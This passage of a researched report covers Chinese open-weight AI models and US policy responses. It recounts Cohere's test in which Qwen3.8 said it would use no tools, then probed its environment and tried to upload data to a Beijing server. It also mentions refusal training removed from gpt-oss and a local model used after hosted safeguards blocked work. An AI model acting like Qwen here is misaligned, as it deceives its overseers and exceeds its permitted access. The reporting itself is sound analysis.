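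Memorisation may not be the whole explanation. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) argues that random rewards mainly change how varied a model's answers are, and that the problems used in its own training runs were not among the sources listed for Qwen2.5-Math. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) found that random rewards could also bring out existing abilities in Llama and in OLMo 2, an American model. The question is still open, partly because Alibaba has not published Qwen's training data, so Wu and colleagues had to infer its contents from the model's behaviour. OLMo's developer publishes its training data, so researchers can check it directly.

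The dispute matters for safety because researchers use the same kind of training to study how models learn to cheat, and how to stop them. Gupta and Joshi describe experiments in which Qwen2.5-7B scored 72 per cent on MATH-500 when the rewards for 40 per cent of questions were wrong, compared with 76 per cent when all the rewards were correct. Llama 3.1-8B's performance collapsed when the rewards for 30 per cent of questions were wrong. A researcher who had tested only Qwen would have concluded that faulty rewards do little damage.

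It is harder to know whether findings carry over to the closed models that most people use. Emergent misalignment occurs in both kinds of model, but at very different rates. Drake and Eberstadt recount that Betley and colleagues saw it in about 20 per cent of GPT-4o's answers and about half of the newer GPT-4.1's, but in only 4.7 per cent of a Qwen coding model's. The effect of the training method may also differ. Full fine-tuning on insecure code barely affected Qwen2.5-32B, whereas Wang and colleagues (2025) found that it made GPT-4o misbehave broadly once about three quarters of the code examples were bad. Experiments on Qwen can therefore show that a problem exists and suggest how it works, but they are a poor guide to how common it will be in a stronger closed model.

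### Whether Western models would have served as well

The benefit of releasing a model, like the risk, depends on what other models are available. If researchers could have done the same work with Llama, the Chinese companies deserve little credit for it.

Researchers could probably have done much of their work on small and medium-sized models with Western ones. Llama appeared in 58.7 per cent of the papers that used several model families in 2024, so research on open weights was well established before R1. Emergent misalignment also occurs in Western models. Drake and Eberstadt cite a technique that reduced it about tenfold in a Qwen coding model and about sixfold in a model from the French company Mistral. They chose Qwen2.5 for their own work for practical reasons. They needed a model that wrote good prose and was available both with and without its final training, and 32 billion weights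 was the largest size they could train both ways on their hardware. They also used versions with 7 and 14 billion weights. Qwen is convenient because Alibaba publishes many sizes and variants, but a Western company could do the same.

Researchers studying reasoning models had fewer alternatives to DeepSeek and Alibaba. In July 2025 Wu and colleagues named three leading reasoning models, OpenAI's o1, DeepSeek's R1 and Alibaba's QwQ, and only the two Chinese models had public weights. OpenAI released its open-weight gpt-oss models the following month. Even after that, the strongest open-weight models were mostly Chinese, and some behaviour, such as GLM-5.3's reasoning about its own training, may appear only in quite capable models.

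A second strong model family also helps researchers check whether results from the first apply more widely. Comparison with Llama showed that Qwen responds unusually to random rewards, and a researcher who had only Llama would have risked mistaking its quirks for general behavior. The Chinese releases deserve a good deal of credit for research on reasoning and on the most capable open models, but less for other safety research.

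Chinese open-weight models also weaken one objection to Western companies withholding their weights, which is that it leaves outside researchers without a capable model to study. Those researchers still cannot examine the models the companies sell.

### The Qwen model that tried to contact Beijing

Many businesses run open-weight models on their own machines to keep their data there. On 26 October 2026 the Canadian AI company Cohere challenged the assumption that this works. It had given Qwen3.8-Flash-Next, which Alibaba released in August, a Microsoft security exercise that involved writing a rule to detect malicious downloads.

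*Cohere says Alibaba's Qwen3.8 tried to upload a file to Beijing* (Constantin, 2026) describes the model's behavior in Cohere's test environment. Qwen3.8 wrote in its reasoning that it would not use any tools. It then listed the files in a temporary folder, checked which transfer programs the machine had, read the network settings and tried to upload a short test string to an Alibaba storage server in Beijing. The upload failed because the test environment had no outside connection.

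Cohere saw this in fewer than one call in 100,000, and the model wrote a normal rule when given the same prompt again. At that rate, a service handling 10 million calls a week could see up to 100 such attempts in that time. Cohere then gave the model the beginning of its own command and had it complete the command hundreds of times. In 23 to 36 per cent of the completions, the model tried to reach an address from which cloud servers collect temporary access keys. Because Cohere supplied the start of a suspicious command, these percentages don't estimate how often the model would begin one on its own.

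Cohere could not tell whether the upload was deliberate or left over from training. Researchers quoted by TechCrunch thought it was more likely left over, according to Bot Mutiny's *Cohere Says Alibaba's Qwen3.8 Model Tried to Upload a File* (2026). Their view seems more plausible because the string was only a placeholder, and a model built to steal data would presumably have taken something valuable. Alibaba's training data might settle the question, but outsiders cannot see it. On 27 October, KIberblick's *Qwen3.8-Flash-Next* (2026) reported that Alibaba had not answered requests from two news outlets and that people had downloaded the model more than three million times.

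Cohere has a commercial interest in the story. AsiaOne's *Alibaba AI model secretly tried to reach Beijing server in test* (2026) calls Cohere a rival of Alibaba, and Cohere sells models that businesses can run privately to customers who might otherwise choose Qwen. Cohere's *Concerning behavior from a popular open-weight AI model* opens by questioning whether hosting such a model makes a company secure. Cohere's commercial interest is a reason for another team to repeat the test, which is possible because the weights are public. The incident also suggests the simple precaution of running the model on a machine that can connect only to approved addresses.

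### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, a swarm of AI agents, later identified as OpenAI's, broke into Hugging Face's servers. News reports differ on who used a Chinese model in the response and why. Xinhua reported that OpenAI used one to investigate, while Fortune (2026) reported that Hugging Face used one to detect and understand the attack.

Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) is the account closest to the events. The company's monitoring system, which uses language models to sort security alerts, detected the intrusion. Its staff then had to make sense of more than 17,000 recorded actions. They first tried leading models through commercial services, but the providers' safeguards blocked the requests because they contained real attack commands. So they ran GLM-5.2 on their own machines. It helped them reconstruct the attack in hours instead of the days they would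 have expected, and running it locally kept the attackers' data, including stolen passwords and keys, within the company.

Hugging Face advises other defenders to have a capable model ready on their own hardware before an attack, but says its experience "is not an argument against safety measures on hosted models". GLM-5.2 was useful because it did not refuse the work. However, a model that cannot tell defenders from attackers has to help both or refuse both, and CAISI's tests showed the same willingness to help when the task was to build an exploit.

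Hugging Face does not say whether it tried gpt-oss or another Western open-weight model, so the case does not show that only a Chinese model would have worked. The obstacle was also the filters on the hosted services, which a provider could have relaxed for security teams it had already vetted, without publishing any weights. Hugging Face had no such arrangement that week, but it did have the computing power to run GLM-5.2, which many smaller organisations would lack.

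## How Western labs and governments responded

American companies and officials began arguing about Chinese open weights in January 2025, before Hugging Face's staff turned to a Chinese model in an emergency. Within two weeks of R1's release, Sam Altman of OpenAI said the company needed a different approach to openness, and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for tighter limits on China's supply of chips. Others later proposed conditions on open release that would apply to every developer.

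### OpenAI's change of position

On 31 January 2025, a Reddit user asked OpenAI's Sam Altman about releasing model weights. Altman replied that OpenAI was discussing it and had been "on the wrong side of history" (Willison 2025), a phrase AFP used in its headline, *Sam Altman says OpenAI is ‘on the wrong side of history’* (2025). He also said that not everyone at OpenAI agreed and that the matter was not then its highest priority.

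OpenAI published gpt-oss six months later. *Can open-weight models ever be safe?*, an opinion article by Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel in the newsletter Transformer, describes how the company tested it first. OpenAI delayed the release in July 2025 for more safety testing and, under controlled conditions, fine-tuned the model to perform malicious tasks, as an attacker might. It concluded that gpt-oss was not "substantially" more dangerous than existing models, open or closed, and released the weights.

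This was a test of marginal risk, and Özcan and colleagues object that the baseline for such tests keeps shifting. Every strong open-weight model raises the existing level of risk against which the next one is judged, so the Chinese releases probably made gpt-oss easier to approve. OpenAI also judged the result by its own rules, without outside oversight. It still did more than DeepSeek and Alibaba, which released models of similar ability within weeks and presented no comparable tests. Users have since posted hundreds of versions of gpt-oss with the refusal training removed, which OpenAI had assumed was possible when it tested the model.

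### Amodei's case for chip controls

Two days before Altman's remark, Dario Amodei had praised DeepSeek's engineering in *On DeepSeek and Export Controls* but denied that it changed the economics of AI. He guessed that the cost of training a model of a given ability falls about fourfold a year. V3 came close to American models that were 7 to 10 months older, at a cost roughly in line with that trend. Companies spend such savings on training better models, so their total spending keeps rising.

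Amodei expected that building AI smarter than almost all humans at almost everything would take millions of chips and at least tens of billions of dollars, and would most likely happen in 2026 or 2027. DeepSeek reportedly had about 50,000 advanced chips, worth around $1 billion. Some of those had probably reached China before the US banned them, and smugglers may have brought in others, but purchases worth $100 billion would be much harder to hide. Export controls could therefore determine whether China had such systems at all, and Amodei thought R1 made the controls more important.

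The essay does not discuss whether DeepSeek should have published its weights, but Jordan Schneider of ChinaTalk, a podcast and newsletter, asked Amodei about it a week later. Amodei called the availability of weights mostly "a red herring" and said that a model's power was what mattered. Amodei did not want a very powerful model to reach China, whether through theft or publication, but was not greatly concerned about weaker ones. This amounts to a case for restraint in publishing models above some level of ability, which Amodei did not specify.

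In the same interview, Amodei said Anthropic had tested whether models would produce information about bioweapons that users could not find on Google or easily find in textbooks. He said DeepSeek's model "did the worst of basically any model we'd ever tested" because nothing blocked it from answering. He did not say which DeepSeek model was tested or give any scores. The finding is consistent with DeepSeek's own later assessment of R1, but it mainly concerns refusals, which anyone who downloads the model can remove. Amodei did not think the models of the time were dangerous in this way yet, but he thought they might become so later that year or the next.

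Amodei also wanted chip controls for safety reasons. With a two-year lead, US companies could spend six months making their systems safe and still be ahead, but if the two countries were level, neither would risk the delay. Two years was the longest lead Amodei thought feasible. To reach that, the controls would have had to more than double the lead over DeepSeek, which was then 7 to 10 months by the essay's estimate. Instead, AISI found in 2026 that the best open-weight models were 4 to 7 months behind in cyber skills, so a six-month delay could use up the whole lead in that area. The comparison is rough because it leaves out unreleased models, and Chinese developers might have caught up sooner without the controls.

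Schneider asked Amodei about Nvidia's objection that restricting China's access to American chips creates customers for the Chinese chipmaker Huawei. Amodei accepted that China would probably catch up over 10 to 15 years, but expected the critical period to come by 2030 at the latest. 404 Media's *Anthropic CEO Says Limiting China’s Access to AI Chips Is 'Existentially Important'* was harsher, summarising Amodei's essay as a choice between all-powerful AI owned by Americans and all-powerful AI owned by the Chinese.

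### Conditions for every developer

Özcan and colleagues want standards for open release that do not depend on which company or country made the model. Stricter conditions would apply to more capable models, and some weights might eventually go only to verified users with an approved purpose. The standards could begin as voluntary guidelines and later become law.

They also call for more research on safeguards that still work after a model is downloaded, such as removing dangerous knowledge from it, though critics say that current methods either damage useful abilities or are too easy to get around. They also propose that companies that make DNA to order screen requests more rigorously and that power grids adopt stronger cybersecurity standards. These defences would help regardless of which country's model an attacker had downloaded, so they need no agreement with China.

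Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, observes in his newsletter *Import AI 465* that most ideas about AI policy assume a few controllable companies, and that strong open weights such as Kimi K3's invalidate this assumption. The same issue describes a proposal by Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, for an American standards body to which developers would submit models up to 30 days before release, voluntarily at first. Hassabis hoped it would lead to international standards, but an American body has no obvious authority over Chinese developers.

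Ion Stoica, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, makes a similar objection in Hall's September 2026 article, *China's open AI models are testing America's approach to AI safety*. Stoica doubts that restricting American developers would stop malicious people elsewhere from getting comparable models, and he also dislikes leaving the most powerful systems to a few companies. His first objection is strong against a rule that binds only Americans but weaker against common standards. DeepSeek's December policy suggests that a Chinese company can accept conditions on release, at least when it writes them itself.

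### Washington's support for open weights

President Biden's executive order on AI contained little about open models, according to the newsletter Interconnects. The order grouped them with other models that needed testing before release if their training took more than 10^26 calculations. A later report from a Biden-era agency was much more favourable to open models but had less power to set policy.

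The Trump administration went further in its *2025 AI Action Plan* of 23 July 2025. The plan argued that open models had "geostrategic value" because they could become global standards in business and research, and it called for leading American ones "founded on American values". It left release decisions to each developer. Its recommended actions on open models were to make computing power easier to obtain, support research and encourage small businesses to adopt the models. None set safety conditions for a release. A separate action directed CAISI to test Chinese models for censorship and Communist Party talking points.

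The plan treated open models largely as a means of competing for influence, and it did not ask American companies to withhold weights for safety reasons. This left the administration with no obvious objection to Chinese companies publishing their weights, and when it confronted one of them in 2026, it complained about copying.

### The dispute over Kimi K3

Distillation means training one model on the outputs of another. Developers often do it with their own models, but companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic forbid customers to copy theirs this way. In July 2026 Michael Kratsios, the White House's science and technology director, accused Moonshot of using distillation to copy Anthropic's most advanced model, according to AFP's *White House accuses China's Moonshot of stealing Anthropic AI* (2026).

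AsiaOne's *China accuses US of 'AI hegemonism', threatens countermeasures over potential probes* (2026) gives the fullest account of the dispute. Kratsios said the government had information indicating that Moonshot had distilled Claude Fable 5 to develop Kimi K3, using an internal platform that switched between access methods to avoid detection. In February, Anthropic had said that it had linked more than 3.4 million interactions with its models to Moonshot, and that Moonshot had used hundreds of fraudulent accounts. That figure is evidence of large-scale use, but it predates Kimi K3 by five months and cannot show how much of the new model's ability came from Claude.

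Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent threatened financial sanctions and a place on the Entity List, which restricts a company's access to American technology. He said the US supported open-source AI, but that "open source is not open season on American IP". Moonshot told a Chinese newspaper that Kimi K3's gains came from its own changes to the model's architecture. China's commerce ministry said the threats had no factual or legal basis, accused the US of "AI hegemonism" and promised "all necessary measures" if Washington harmed Chinese interests.

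Distillation matters to the safety debate because it works through a developer's ordinary service, so keeping a model's weights private does not prevent it. A developer can look for false accounts, or hide the model's written reasoning, which Amodei said makes distillation much harder. If Kratsios was right, Moonshot copied some of a closed model's abilities into weights that anyone can now download and use without Anthropic's monitoring.

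Kratsios also alleged that Moonshot had acquired servers with advanced Nvidia chips and used others in Thailand, probably to train its models. Stan (2026) reports in *White House: Moonshot used banned Nvidia chips for Kimi K3* that Nvidia's chief executive disagreed with the White House's account. If the charge is true, it supports Amodei's view that advanced chips matter and casts doubt on how well the US has enforced its controls. Renting chips abroad lets a company train models without importing the hardware, and in November 2026 the US government introduced a rule on such remote access.

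Chip controls come closest of the American measures to addressing the weakness in the case for restraint, because they could make good substitutes scarcer. But they cannot recall weights that are already public, and they may encourage open release if Webster is right about the effect of a chip shortage.

### The July 2026 letter

On 24 July, two days after the accusation against Moonshot, a group of technology companies published a letter defending open weights. Microsoft organised the letter, which Simon Willison (2026), in *Open letters about AI development*, read as an attempt to stop the US from banning or limiting open weights on safety grounds. Constantin (2026), in *Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta back open AI. OpenAI didn't*, counted 25 signatories at launch, without OpenAI, Google or Anthropic. Xinhua's *Tech companies, organizations urge U.S. support for open-weight AI models* (2026) later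 listed 32, including OpenAI. By 3 August there were more than 270, including Google but not Anthropic.

Microsoft's letter *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026) acknowledges that developers lose control of weights once they publish them and that modified versions are hard to trace. The signatories still argue against prohibition, because defenders need models as capable as the attackers' and outsiders can find and fix flaws in open models. Closed models can also fail, and if a few companies hold all the strongest ones, a single failure affects many users. The signatories defend distillation as a common technique and want targeted legal measures against unlawful copying instead of broad restrictions.

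Commey's model supports part of the argument about defenders, but the letter does not address casual attackers and gives no level of danger at which a developer should withhold a model. Many signatories would also profit from wider use of open models. Nvidia sells the chips that run them, and Microsoft and Amazon rent out computing power.

Brookings' *Why open-weight models are crucial for American AI leadership* (2026) adds that American rules penalising open weights would hand leadership in open models to other countries. This argument is about competition and could be correct even if each new release made misuse easier.

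### Four disputes in one

Arguments about Chinese models often run several worries together, and restraint on weights bears on them very differently.

| Worry | Source of the problem | Effect of Western companies withholding weights |
|---|---|---|
| Misuse | People can run a capable model without the developer's filters or monitoring | Delays people who have no good enough substitute |
| Data sent to China | Users send data to a server that a Chinese company controls | None on that server; may leave fewer alternatives |
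| Censorship or hidden flaws | The developer chose training data that outsiders cannot inspect | None on the Chinese model; may leave fewer alternatives |
| Commercial rivalry | Free models undercut paid ones, and rivals may copy through distillation | Protects the weights themselves but does not stop distillation |

The China technology expert Samm Sacks argues in Semafor that data safety depends on "who owns and operates" the server. A business that uses DeepSeek's own service sends its data to DeepSeek. Running the weights on its own machines normally avoids this, although Cohere's test of Qwen showed a possible exception.

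Western companies that withhold their weights may worsen the data and censorship problems, because a customer who needs to run a model privately and finds no good Western one may choose Qwen. The Action Plan's case for publishing American weights is strongest on these problems, while misuse is the strongest reason to withhold them. Officials who want to reduce both kinds of risk could support releasing models below a dangerous level of ability and restricting those above it, which is close to what Özcan and colleagues propose.

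### What changed in practice

Gpt-oss was a real change for OpenAI, but the company kept the weights closed for GPT-5, which it released the same month. Hall reports that in September 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic were still keeping their most powerful models closed. Google similarly releases the weights of its Gemma models but not those of the stronger Gemini.

Smaller American developers also published models. The ATOM Project, a campaign for American open models, counted roughly 20 labs each in the US and China releasing good models in November 2025. Many of the American models were smaller and had stricter licences, which the campaign thought limited their impact. Ai2, a research institute, was the most open of the American labs, but most of its Olmo models were small. Hall cites a Mozilla report that seven of the ten most-used models on OpenRouter, a marketplace for AI models, were Chinese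 and open-weight in August 2026.

American companies therefore changed what they said more than how they handled their best models. OpenAI and Google could sign the July letter without committing to publish anything in particular. They release weaker models and withhold their strongest, which is consistent with a concern about misuse but also protects the products that earn the most money, so this practice does not show which motive mattered more.

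It is also hard to say how much of this DeepSeek caused. Altman made his remark eleven days after R1's release and admitted at about the same time that DeepSeek had reduced OpenAI's lead, which is fairly good evidence that R1 influenced the discussion. But Fortune (2025) reported that industry insiders saw broader reasons for OpenAI's change, including businesses' demand for flexible models and a shrinking lead over competitors generally. Meta had also been giving away Llama for some time.

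The other responses also reflected views that predated R1. Amodei had called for stronger chip controls a few weeks before his essay on DeepSeek, and the US had restricted chip exports since 2022. The favourable Biden-era report on open models preceded the Action Plan. R1 gave people on each side a new example for a position that many of them already held. The dates alone don't show whether OpenAI would have released gpt-oss without R1, though internal records from before January 2025 might.

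### Slowing down with a rival close behind

In November 2026 Amodei, and separately Altman and OpenAI's president Greg Brockman, proposed limits on the pace of AI development. Amodei had acknowledged a difficulty with any such limit in the 2025 interview, when he agreed with opponents of regulation that China would move ahead if the US slowed down alone.

How much of its lead the US would lose in a pause depends partly on how Chinese companies make progress. If they rely heavily on distillation, they would slow down too, because American companies would release fewer new models for them to copy. If Moonshot's account of Kimi K3 is right, they could continue at much the same speed, and the best open-weight model would match the best closed one sooner than it would without a pause.

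Agreement between the American and Chinese governments could reduce this problem. Amodei was sceptical in 2025, saying that China had reportedly shown little interest in earlier American overtures on AI safety and that only compelling evidence of danger was likely to change that. In September 2026 the two sides discussed AI during trade consultations, which Xinhua's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) called candid and constructive. Xi Jinping then met President Trump in Washington.

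After the summit both governments announced a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and a channel for communicating about AI incidents. ChinaTechNews's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the two statements, which are nearly identical except that the White House calls the technology "super intelligence", Trump's preferred term. Wu's Associated Press report, *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel* (2026), says the summit produced no major breakthroughs, although some experts considered the steps towards cooperation important. On 11 November the Russian state outlet Sputnik quoted Bessent as saying the dialogue had begun (*US, China Launch New AI Dialogue*, 2026).

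These are commitments to talk, and they do not require either government to restrict open weights. The incident channel could help if, for example, an AI agent from one country broke into computers in the other. It would help less if someone misused a downloaded model, because the developer could not withdraw the copies. Any shared rule on when to publish model weights would have to come out of the dialogue, and both governments had so far encouraged their own companies to release open models.
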